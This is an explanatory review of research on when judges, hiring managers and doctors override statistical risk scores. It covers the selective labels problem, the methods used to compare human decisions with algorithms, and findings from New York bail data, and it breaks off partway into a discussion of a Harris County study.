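# Evidence on Human Overrides of Algorithmic Predictions in Bail, Hiring and Medicine

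## What an override is and what it might add

Courts, employers and hospitals often give decision-makers a statistical prediction to consult first. A judge sees an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court, a hiring manager sees a test score, and a doctor sees a patient's chance of a heart attack. In most of these settings, the human can still act against the prediction, which researchers call an override. They study why people override predictions and whether doing so makes decisions better or worse. These questions grew out of a 1950s dispute among psychologists over whether a formula could predict behaviour better than a trained clinician.

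Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 45-year-old man for burglary. He has one old conviction and has never missed a court date. Court staff enter these facts into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used US pretrial score based on age and eight facts about charges and criminal history. He scores near the bottom of its scales for missing court and for a new arrest, so the staff recommend release. The judge then reads a note from the arresting officer saying that the man told a witness she would be sorry if she testified, and detains him despite the recommendation.

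The number that the staff computed is a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely an outcome is. The algorithm can be simple, like the PSA, which is a public table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Somebody has to choose a cutoff to turn the score into a recommendation, with release at or below the cutoff and detention above it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, write this as a rule: release if $a(X) \le s$, where $a(X)$ is the score computed from the recorded facts $X$ and $s$ is the designer's cutoff. The judge sees $X$ and also $V$, information the algorithm lacks, which economists call private information. She uses both to form her own estimate $h$ and releases if $h \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is her own cutoff. An override is any case in which her decision differs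 from the algorithm's recommendation. It is a harsh override if she detains someone the algorithm would release, and a lenient override if she releases someone it would detain. Discretion is the permission to override in either direction.

Recommendations vary considerably from place to place. In the mid-Atlantic city, the lowest scores lead to a recommendation of release without conditions (about a quarter of cases), and middling scores to one of release with regular check-ins by phone or in person. The top score for a new arrest leads to a recommendation to detain. The PSA, by contrast, does not itself recommend release or detention, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts in using the tool. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. APPR (2022) advises that the table should never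 include detention. If a court follows this advice, a judge who detains someone has gone outside the table, and a researcher has to decide whether to count that as an override.

The decisions also differ. A bail hearing takes place within a day or two of arrest. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe the judge's options: release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, require cash, or refuse release. The outcome at stake is pretrial misconduct, usually a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. A hiring manager chooses among applicants, and the result shows up months later in how long the new employee stays or how well they perform. A doctor decides whether to order a test or start a treatment, which depends on whether the patient has an illness or will develop it. In medicine,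 treatment can change the outcome that the score predicts, so a patient who takes a drug and never has a stroke may or may not have needed the drug.

### Why people override

The most promising reason for an override is that the human has predictive information the algorithm lacks. Soon after New Jersey adopted the PSA, the state's Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0* (Porrino, 2017) that the tool did not account for well-known predictors of domestic violence. The inputs listed in APPR's *How the PSA Works* include prior convictions, pending charges and missed court dates, but nothing about the relationship between the accused and the victim. A judge who hears about that relationship from the victim may well predict another assault better than the score does.

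Information outside the score helps only if it predicts the outcome and the judge gives it roughly the right weight. Angelova and colleagues found that an out-of-state address, which judges in the city they studied could see, did little to predict misconduct. The extra warnings that pretrial officers attached to about 10% of cases predicted it much better.

A judge can also accept all of the algorithm's estimates and still override it because she uses a different cutoff for detention. If the designer's cutoff is a 30% chance of misconduct and hers is 20%, she will detain defendants whose estimated risk falls between the two and agree with the algorithm about everyone else. Cutoffs seem to vary widely. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that release rates in New York City differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. This gap is unfair to defendants,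 who do not choose their judge, but we cannot infer from it which judges are better at spotting risk.

A human may also override an algorithm to pursue a goal that the algorithm's target leaves out, which economists call an omitted payoff. A hiring score might predict who will stay for a year, while the manager wants somebody who can train the rest of the team. Rejecting a high scorer who can't train others is then not a mistake, even if that applicant would have stayed.

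Whether an override reflects a different goal or better information can depend on local law, as the example of the threatened witness shows. New Jersey's statute on risk assessment did not require the tool to include factors about obstruction of justice (New Jersey, 2014). The state's list of what a judge may consider before ordering detention includes the risk of obstruction separately from the recommendation that staff obtain with the tool (New Jersey, 2022). In *State v. Lopez Carrera*, the New Jersey Supreme Court confirmed that judges may detain a defendant who poses a substantial risk of obstruction, after assessing that person individually. A New Jersey judge could therefore agree that the man would appear for trial and avoid a new arrest, and still lawfully hold him to prevent obstruction. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new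 arrest, so the threat matters only if it helps predict one of those.

An override can also add noise, which is variation in decisions that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an example from sentencing rather than bail. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there. A football result doesn't make a defendant more dangerous, so a judge who overrides a risk score because of it discards whatever information the score had and adds none.

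Bias, by contrast, is error that consistently runs in one direction. In 2018, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked for it in bail decisions by studying marginal defendants, the ones a judge only just decides to release. If judges hold everybody to one standard, marginal Black and white defendants should be rearrested at similar rates. Ludwig and Mullainathan recount that the rate was lower for Black defendants, which suggests that judges required them to be lower risk before releasing them. The study covered bail decisions in general, not overrides of a score. Still, a judge with this bias who also had a score would tend to make harsh overrides for Black defendants whom the algorithm had correctly rated as low risk.

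These reasons are hard to tell apart in a single case. The judge who detains the burglar may be responding to the threat, a bad morning, and the man's race, yet may sincerely name only the threat. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many decisions.

### Prediction and judgment

Economists use the word "judgment" in a narrow sense that separates disputes about facts from disputes about values. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from the textbook model of a decision, in which a person picks an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$ and receives a payoff $u(x, \theta)$. Prediction narrows down $\theta$, while judgment is the work of finding out $u$, or how good or bad each action would be in each state. For example, a bank deciding whether to block a card payment needs a prediction of whether the payment is fraudulent.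 It also needs judgment to work out how much it loses by refusing an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

Their medical example shows how much the decision can depend on the second part. A machine reads a scan and gives a mass in a patient's liver about a two-thirds chance of being benign and a one-third chance of being malignant. Suppose a needless biopsy does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 10 (the harm figures are invented). The expected harm is then about 0.7 for the biopsy and 3.3 for leaving the mass alone, so the doctor should order the biopsy. If the patient is frail and a needless biopsy does 6 units of harm, the expected harm of the biopsy rises to 4 and it is better to wait, even though the prediction is the same. In general, if a needless biopsy does harm $c$ and a missed cancer does harm $m$, the doctor should order a biopsy when the chance of cancer exceeds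 $c/(c+m)$, which is about 9% for the first patient and 37.5% for the second.

That fraction is a cutoff, and every cutoff in a bail or hiring tool implies a ratio like it, even if the designer never wrote it down. A judge who overrides because she would set $s$ lower disagrees with the designer about judgment in the economists' sense, while a judge who overrides because she has heard from the victim disputes the algorithm's prediction. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, call the skill of turning a prediction into the right action "payoff judgment", to distinguish it from the skill of noticing where work could be improved.

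In everyday English, "judgment" often includes prediction. People say that an experienced magistrate has good judgment when she can sense which defendants will flee, but an economist would call that prediction. "Clinical judgment" in psychology likewise means a forecast that a clinician makes in their head. The two senses are easy to confuse in an argument about who should decide. Someone who says that people must keep the final say because machines lack judgment could mean that people know better what matters, or that they are better at foreseeing what will happen. Researchers can use data on missed court dates to test the second claim, but not to settle how many missed court dates would justify jailing one more person.

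### Meehl and the broken leg

Most of the older literature is about foresight. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether a clinician or a formula is better at using facts about a person to make a prediction. Meehl had about 20 studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. For example, in a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading interview notes, personality and aptitude scores and an eight-page form, and meeting each student. An equation with two inputs, high school record and one aptitude test, predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's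 grades better.

Grove and Meehl reported a meta-analysis of 136 such studies, in fields from medical diagnosis to parole and job performance. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equally accurate in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was roughly as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The 8 exceptions had no field or profession in common, and more experienced clinicians did little or no better against the formula than novices. A smaller meta-analysis from 2006 had similar results. According to Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), 52% of its 48 predictions favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinician.

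In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and they never had less. This extra information was not enough to make them outperform the formula. But these studies mostly compared a person working alone with a formula working alone. A judge with a risk score has an easier job, since she can follow the score nearly every time and use her own judgment only in the rare case where she knows something it doesn't reflect.

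Meehl granted that clinicians could notice facts that a statistical table leaves out. In his example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict a night at home, but the table cannot account for it because nobody recorded broken legs. A clinician who claims an exception is still making a prediction, so Meehl proposed counting how often each clinician's exceptions turn out to be right.

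Recht objects that such counting almost guarantees that the formula will do better. Take everyone with the same recorded facts $x$, and let $q_x$ be the share of them who have the outcome. If each prediction $p$ is scored by its squared error, the group's average error is $q_x(1-p)^2 + (1-q_x)p^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals the group's rate, $q_x$. A table of past rates will come close to this best prediction as long as the future resembles the past. A clinician with the same facts can match the best prediction but not improve on it.

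The proof is sound, but it applies only when both sides have the same facts, and Glotz's broken leg is not recorded. The rates are far apart between Fridays with a broken leg and Fridays without one, so someone who can see the leg can beat the table. Overrides can therefore improve predictions in principle, and Meehl's count is the way to check whether a particular judge's overrides do. Nobody can complete that count for the man in the New Jersey jail, because he is locked up and no one will ever observe whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this gap in the data the selective labels problem.

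## How researchers compare a human with an algorithm when outcomes are missing

A hypothetical judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 of the defendants. Sixteen of the 80 miss court or commit a new offence, so her failure rate is 20%. An algorithm that ranks the same 100 defendants by risk would also release 80, including 70 whom the judge releases. Twelve of those 70 fail. The judge detains the other 10, so nobody knows whether they would have failed.

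The algorithm's failure rate is 15% (12 out of 80) if none of the 10 would have failed, and 27.5% (22 out of 80) if all of them would have. The judge's 20% falls inside that range, so we can't tell who did better.

The comparison depends on the two groups about whom the judge and the algorithm disagree. The judge released 10 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 4 of them failed (16 minus 12). The algorithm would instead have released 10 people whom she detained. It does better than she did if fewer than 4 of those people would have failed, and worse if more than 4 would have. Suppose more lenient judges have released similar defendants, and about a fifth of them failed. We might then expect 2 failures among the 10. That would give the algorithm a failure rate of 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower than the judge's.

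Angelova and colleagues show that researchers can leave the 10 detained people out of the calculation only if the judge's choices within the algorithm's release group were unrelated to risk. The algorithm's failure rate would then be that of the people it agreed with the judge about, 12 out of 70 or 17.1%. But suppose she detained the 10 because she knew something alarming about them, and 8 would have failed. The algorithm's true rate would then be 20 out of 80, or 25%, and using 17.1% would make a good judge look bad.

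Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a "label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. He could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that an officer approved and the algorithm would have refused, but he had no repayment records for loans that an officer refused and the algorithm would have approved. The same problem arises wherever people screen other people. A firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a hospital often never learns whether an untested patient was ill.

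Bail is more complicated because the judge doesn't fully control which defendants' outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set a sum of money, which the defendant then pays or fails to pay. Some outcomes are therefore missing because the defendant was poor, regardless of what the judge thought of the risk.

### Comparing at the same release rate

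In the example, the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people. If they didn't, the comparison would be unfair. A judge who releases only the 40 safest-looking defendants will usually have a lower failure rate than an algorithm that releases 80, even if she is worse at telling people apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore move the algorithm's cutoff until it releases the same share as the judge, and then take the difference in failure rates:

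$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the failure rate among the people judge $j$ released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the failure rate the algorithm would have had at $s(j)$, the score cutoff that matches her release rate. A positive difference means she did worse than the algorithm. In the example, the difference is 20% minus 17.5%, or 2.5 percentage points.

This same-rate comparison also removes overrides that come only from a different cutoff. Suppose the tool's designer would release 90 of the 100 defendants, and the judge ranks the defendants' risk in the same order as the algorithm but wants to release only 80. She makes 10 harsh overrides. To calculate $\Delta M$, the researcher tightens the cutoff until the algorithm also releases 80. These are the same 80 people the judge released, so the failure rates are identical and $\Delta M$ is zero. The same holds for any judge whose own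 estimate $h$ always rises with the algorithm's score $a(X)$, because the rules $h \le \tau$ and $a(X) \le s(j)$ then select the same people.

So $\Delta M$ can differ from zero only if the judge ranks some defendants differently from the algorithm. It can also be zero when their rankings differ, because her good and bad departures from the algorithm may cancel out. And because the measure takes her release rate as given, we can't use it to judge whether 80 was the right number of people to release.

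### Filling in the missing outcomes

To calculate $M_{s(j)}$, a researcher still has to deal with the missing outcomes of the people the judge detained. The simplest way is to impute them, which means filling in each one using people with similar recorded characteristics. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail in New York City, assigned each detained defendant the failure rate of released defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal histories. It built the risk score on one part of the data and the imputations on another, so that overfitting would not make the score look more accurate than it was.

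Imputation assumes that, among defendants with the same record, those the judge detained are as risky as those the judge released. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The assumption is poorly suited to a study of overrides because it rules out the possibility that judges have useful private information. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a judge who can see gang tattoos that no database records. If tattoos predict crime and the judge detains every young defendant who has one, the released young defendants are all untattooed. Imputation then assigns the untattooed defendants' low risk to the tattooed ones, so an algorithm that would release the tattooed defendants looks much safer than it is.

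*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, used in earlier work, that fills in a bad outcome wherever several decision makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This assumes that people are right whenever they agree, so it can't show whether they share a mistake.

A more cautious researcher can report the whole range of possible results, as with the 15% to 27.5% above. These bounds need almost no assumptions, but they are often too wide to use. Angelova and colleagues calculated them for the mid-Atlantic judges they studied, assuming first that no detained defendant would have failed if released, and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

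D'Amour explains that the width of the range depends on how often the human refuses somebody the algorithm would accept. In the example, the human refused 10 of the 80 people the algorithm would accept, so the range is 12.5 percentage points wide. An algorithm is easy to evaluate if it would release few of the people the judge detained, and nearly impossible to evaluate if it would release all of them.

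Bounds can still settle some questions. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups. If outcomes are missing at random, they can identify the trade-off exactly. Without assumptions about which outcomes are missing, they generally get only a range. Even then, they can sometimes construct one alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

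Instead of imputing every missing outcome or assuming nothing about them, researchers can limit how much unrecorded factors could matter. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a general method for calculating bounds under such a limit. Kleinberg and colleagues based their limit on the most lenient fifth of judges. If those judges release 70% of defendants at some level of predicted risk, and the prediction matches how those defendants behaved, then at most 30% of defendants at that level can have a much higher risk than predicted. The researchers multiplied the risk of this remaining group by increasing factors, until they were assuming that everyone in it would fail. Even then, the algorithm kept more than half of its estimated advantage over the judges in preventing failures.

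Randomised trials narrow the bounds further. D'Amour was commenting on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which some decision makers see an algorithm's advice and others don't. Suppose each arm of a lending trial has 100 similar applicants, and the algorithm alone would approve 80 of them. In one arm, officers approve 70 of those 80, and 62 repay while 8 default. In the other, officers approve 75, and 60 repay while 15 default. Chance made the two arms alike, so among the algorithm's 80 there must be at least 62 who would repay and at least 15 who would default. Only 3 people are left in doubt, compared with 10 or 5 if we used one arm alone. (The numbers are invented, and a real analysis would have to allow for sampling error.)

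### Strict and lenient judges

Most bail studies have no randomized trial to use, but many courts assign cases in a way that resembles one. Defendants go before whichever judge is on the rota when they arrive, so strict and lenient judges see a similar mix of cases. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. It lets researchers use the outcomes of defendants one judge released to estimate what similar defendants detained by another judge would have done if released.

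Suppose our judge has a lenient colleague who hears a similar 100 cases, releases 90 people, and sees 20 of them fail. A researcher can remove the 10 with the highest risk scores from those 90, which leaves 80, the same number our judge released. If 6 of the 10 had failed, then 14 of the remaining 80 did, or 17.5%, compared with 20% for our judge. All of these outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 90 people. The method is called contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's released group. Kleinberg and colleagues used it to examine which additional people New York's stricter judges detained, compared with the most lenient judges, and whether the algorithm would have picked riskier people.

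Contraction compares the strict judge's decisions with the combined decisions of the lenient judge, who detains 10 people, and the algorithm, which detains 10 more. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting tattoos, the algorithm gets credit for her skill. Contraction therefore requires that, at each level of predicted risk, the people released by lenient and strict judges are about equally risky.

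Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges were better at screening out hidden risks. They trained a predictor only on defendants those judges had released, then applied it to defendants released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had screened better, the predictions would have been too low, but they fitted well. This is reassuring about contraction but much less so about imputation, because the check covers only released defendants. If tattoos signalled a risk the predictor couldn't see and every judge detained everyone with one, the predictions would fit the released defendants perfectly and still be far too low for those in jail.

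Contraction also can't evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the lenient judges detain. It can test whether an algorithm is good at choosing whom else to detain, but a court would want to know whether it is good at choosing whom to release, too.

To cover the other half, a researcher needs the failure rate of everyone the algorithm would release. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) start by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Hardly any of her defendants' outcomes would be missing, and because the rota gives her a typical mix of defendants, the failure rate among those she releases would be close to the average for all defendants. New York has no such judge, so they estimated that failure rate by extrapolating from real judges with high release rates.

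Angelova and colleagues apply the same idea to the defendants at or below a given risk score. Suppose that among judges who release 80% of this group, 17% of the released defendants fail, and among judges who release 90%, 17.25% fail. A straight line through these two points reaches 17.5% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of the algorithm's failure rate at this cutoff. The researchers repeat this for a range of cutoffs and compare the estimates with each judge's actual failure rate.

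This works even if judges differ in skill, which many older methods for comparing judges did not allow. The weak point is the last stretch of the line, where there may be no data. Rambachan (2021) objects in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that the answer may depend heavily on the assumed shape of the line if no judge is extremely lenient. That seems less worrying in the mid-Atlantic city, where at least one judge generally released everybody with a low score. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and using bounds for the rest, and their main result hardly changed.

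Even so, their estimates for individual judges are noisy. They can estimate what share of judges did worse than the algorithm much more reliably than they can identify those judges, so the results would be a poor basis for a chief judge to decide who keeps the right to override.

### Testing a judge against an imitation of herself

A judge may do worse than the algorithm because she puts the wrong weights on facts available to both, such as a defendant's age, or because she reacts badly to things that only she can see. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from recorded facts alone, whether judges would release each defendant. Its training data didn't include who later missed court, so its predictions reflect the judges' habits, including the bad ones.

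The researcher then ranks defendants by the model's estimate of how likely the judge is to release them, simulates releasing as many as she did from the top of the list, and compares the failure rates. This predicted judge follows her general tendencies but lacks her private information. Where her decisions differ from its decisions, something not in the record must have influenced her, perhaps a phone call from the victim or the defendant's clothes. If those things helped her predict, her failure rate should be lower than the predicted judge's.

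If a model trained to imitate a judge's decisions predicts outcomes better than she does, her departures from the model made her predictions worse on average. The model can do better without any information she lacked because it averages over many of her decisions. If she treats a certain kind of defendant harshly on bad mornings and gently on good ones, the model learns roughly how she treats such defendants overall, and the effects of her moods average out. In both New York and the mid-Atlantic city, researchers found judges who predicted less accurately than the models of their own decisions.

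A model trained on many judges combines their judgment, so it might beat an individual judge for the same reason that the average of a crowd's guesses usually beats one person's guess. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore built separate models to imitate individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models still did better than the judges' actual decisions.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word here, because the test also picks up consistent habits that the data don't record. If a judge always detains people with untidy hair, and hair is neither recorded nor predictive of missed court dates, she will do worse than the predicted judge, just as a moody judge would. A judge who releases single parents out of concern for their children may also do worse, if the court's data don't record who has children. The test also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. The predicted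 judge would release some people whom the real one detained, so the researcher still needs contraction or extrapolation to estimate what those people would have done.

### Different goals and different skill

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the mistake of declaring an algorithm better than a human because it does better on one outcome, when the human was also pursuing others. New York law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court. If some judges quietly considered violence as well, they might detain a man who would certainly have come to court but might have attacked somebody. That detention would be an error according to a score trained on missed court dates.

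Researchers can test whether judges were pursuing another goal if they can measure that goal. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether an algorithm built to predict missed court dates would also reduce arrests for violent crimes, and whether it could do so without jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by an estimate of its cost to society. If the algorithm still does better than the judges on these measures, it is harder to believe that the judges were deliberately giving up accuracy on one outcome to do better on another. Researchers cannot check goals that nobody recorded, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail rather than sentencing, where a judge may properly care about remorse, retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime.

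Kleinberg and colleagues also offer an indirect argument based on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Researchers gave bail guidelines to 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, and those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. The argument is that judges who were already balancing all of their goals correctly would have had no reason to change.

But a judge may also follow an official guideline because a bad outcome is easier to defend if the decision matched the rules.

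Preferences are just as easy to confuse with skill. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied this problem among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 similar chest X-rays. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 12 patients and misses 2 cases, while the second diagnoses it in 20 and misses 4. The second must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If he were equally skilled and only more cautious, meaning more willing to treat a healthy patient to avoid missing a sick one, he would have caught every case the first caught and probably more.

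Skill and preferences can also be linked. A radiologist who knows that he often misreads X-rays, and who thinks a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, has good reason to diagnose more people. His low skill then looks like a strong preference for caution. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu used a model in which doctors can differ in both, and Arnold and colleagues built a similar one for bail judges. Such models need assumptions about how skill and preferences vary. The same-rate comparison needs fewer assumptions because researchers don't have to explain why a judge releases as many people as she does. It can still mislead if she uses different cutoffs for different kinds of people, such as parents.

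### Choices that no accurate predictor would make

Rambachan asks whether any judge who predicts accurately could have made these choices, allowing for any cutoff and any private information. This more basic question doesn't require comparing the judge with an algorithm.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed court several times before, and 45% of them fail to appear. She also hears 100 defendants with clean records and releases 50, of whom 4 fail to appear. A more lenient colleague hears 100 similar defendants with clean records and releases 90, of whom 9 fail to appear. Even if all 10 people he detained would have failed to appear, the total would be 19 of his 100. Because the two groups are similar, at most 19 of her 100 would fail to appear too. She released 4 of those 19, so at most 15 of the 50 she detained would have failed to appear. That is 30%, compared with 45%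 of the defendants she released who had missed court before.

Private information cannot explain this pattern. If she predicts accurately and detains everyone above her cutoff, any group she releases must have an average risk at or below the cutoff, and any group she detains must have one at or above it. Yet one group she released failed at a rate of 45%, and one group she detained would have failed at a rate of 30% at most. She could have released the same number of people with fewer failures by releasing more people with clean records and fewer with missed court dates.

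Rambachan writes the condition as

$$\max_{x_1} \mu_1(x_0, x_1) \le \min_{x_1} \bar{\mu}_0(x_0, x_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the failure rate among released people with given characteristics, and $\bar{\mu}_0$ is the highest failure rate that detained people with given characteristics could have had. The characteristics in $x_0$ are ones that may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error, such as race if she is prejudiced. Those in $x_1$, such as past missed court dates, may affect only her prediction. The test compares people who share the same $x_0$, so a prejudiced judge with a separate cutoff for each race can still pass it.

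The result depends on which characteristics the researcher assumes may affect the judge's goals. If every recorded characteristic may affect them, almost any set of decisions could be rational for a judge with unusual enough goals. The result also depends on the bounds placed on the missing outcomes. If the bounds allow that every detained defendant would have failed if released, the judge might have had perfect information about them. Rambachan proves that in either case a mistake can't be detected from the data.

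Using both kinds of assumption, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic errors in predicting missed court dates. The true share could be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. Failing the test doesn't show that an algorithm should replace the judge, since the algorithm may make worse mistakes elsewhere. But the test doesn't require some of the assumptions Kleinberg and colleagues needed when they pooled judges, notably that the judges had the same goals and equally good private information.

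All of these bail studies reduce the judge's choice to release or detention, although she can also require drug treatment or set a bail amount. If treatment helps a defendant stay out of trouble, the judge's failure rate falls, and this appears in $\Delta M$ as better prediction. The algorithm's failure rate also depends on unspecified release conditions. When Kleinberg and colleagues give a detained defendant the failure rate of similar people who were free, they assume that the algorithm could have found a bail amount that worked equally well for him.

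A same-rate comparison also cannot show whether seeing the algorithm's score helped the judge. She might have done worse without it, whether she beat the algorithm or lost to it. To find out, researchers need to compare her decisions with those of similar judges who saw no score.

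## Bail and medical decisions compared with predictions the decision makers never saw

In the best-known comparisons of people and algorithms, the judges and doctors never saw a prediction, so they had none to override. Researchers trained a model on some old cases and worked out what it would have recommended in the rest, years after a judge or doctor had decided them. The results show how well people predict on their own, and so how much room there is for improvement. They don't show what the same people would do with a score, because a judge who predicts badly might follow a good score or ignore it.

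A local non-profit, the Criminal Justice Agency, gave New York City's judges a release recommendation based on six items, such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address or an open criminal case. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared their algorithm with judges who had the result of a simple checklist, and who may or may not have paid attention to it.

### Whom New York's judges released and jailed

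Police made about 1.46 million arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. In 758,027 of these cases, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. Most of the others ended at the first hearing or involved only a ticket to appear in court later. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

The researchers' algorithm combined the results of many small decision trees. It used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and the defendant's age, but no other demographic facts. In most of the New York results, including the most quoted figures, the paper uses "crime" to mean a missed court date rather than an offense such as theft or assault, because that was the only risk the law allowed judges to consider.

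The algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court, and judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, 62.7% were arrested for a new offence, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. These outcomes were recorded, not estimated. The released defendants missed court slightly less often than predicted, which may mean that judges picked the safer ones or that the algorithm overstates risk for the riskiest defendants.

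A high tolerance for risk doesn't seem to explain these releases. If some judges accepted even a 56% risk because they thought jail was so harmful, stricter judges should have started by jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk, and they didn't. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The second most lenient fifth detained more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all of the additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

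Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter judges raised the detention rate by 13 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction with the same 13-point increase.

This comparison answers much of the objection about private information. If the stricter judges jailed low scorers because they knew something alarming about them, those detentions would have prevented more missed court dates than the scores implied. The 18.7% would reflect this, because it is the observed difference between judges with similar cases, but it was still much smaller than the reduction from jailing by score.

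The study's main result also covers the defendants whom even lenient judges jail. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a court that released people strictly in order of predicted risk, lowest first. In the version published in 2018, they estimated that this could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without causing more missed court dates. Out of 1,000 defendants with the average rates above, judges would release 736, and about 112 of those would miss court. If the algorithm released the same number, about 84 would miss court. Alternatively, it could jail about 153 people instead of 264, with the same 112 missed appearances as under the judges.

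These numbers depend on estimates of what jailed people would have done if released, so they are less reliable than the comparison between strict and lenient judges. Under the researchers' worst-case assumption about hidden risk, missed court dates would still fall by more than 12%.

The gains were smaller than in New York in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, arrested between 1990 and 2009. There, the same exercise reduced misconduct by 18.8% or detention by 24.5%. Misconduct here included new arrests, because most of the states involved ask judges to consider public safety as well as flight. In New York, the algorithm's gain was 25% larger than that of an ordinary logistic regression, so most of the gain did not depend on sophisticated machine learning.

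### Violence, race and other goals

Kleinberg and colleagues found that types of misconduct are correlated closely enough that releasing New York defendants using an algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for every category of crime, including the most violent. This suggests that the judges' decisions can't be explained by an effort to prevent violence, since in that case following the algorithm should have released more violent people. An algorithm trained on violent crime could have reduced murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without jailing more people.

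Judges might also give up some accuracy to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants. The algorithm didn't use race, but criminal records and charges are correlated with it, so ranking defendants by risk could make disparities worse. The researchers found that a release rule could reduce both missed court dates and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. A designer has to choose such a rule, because leaving race out of the inputs doesn't guarantee both reductions.

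The judges also showed little sign of sacrificing accuracy for racial equality. Arnold and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently, and the rest from differences in risk.

Goals that nobody recorded are harder to rule out, but researchers can avoid the problem by asking judges for predictions instead of inferring them from decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2. A judge who writes down a probability isn't balancing it against the harm of jail, so different goals can't explain the weak correlation. However, twenty years is a long time to predict, and these were sentencing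 cases, so the study doesn't show how far a bail judge would fall short of an algorithm.

### Noise, or facts missing from the record?

In New York, the predicted judge, a model of the judges' usual decisions, did much better than the real judges. Departing from their usual pattern therefore made the judges' predictions worse on average.

A more recent study, *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), gives a different picture of those departures. It summarised the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas, as a few simple rules for each judge. Between 2% and 33% of a judge's cases didn't fit the rules. The researchers read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these cases and could explain every one. Some came from errors in the data, some from charges in other counties that the data left out, and the rest from details of the case that the judge had mentioned.

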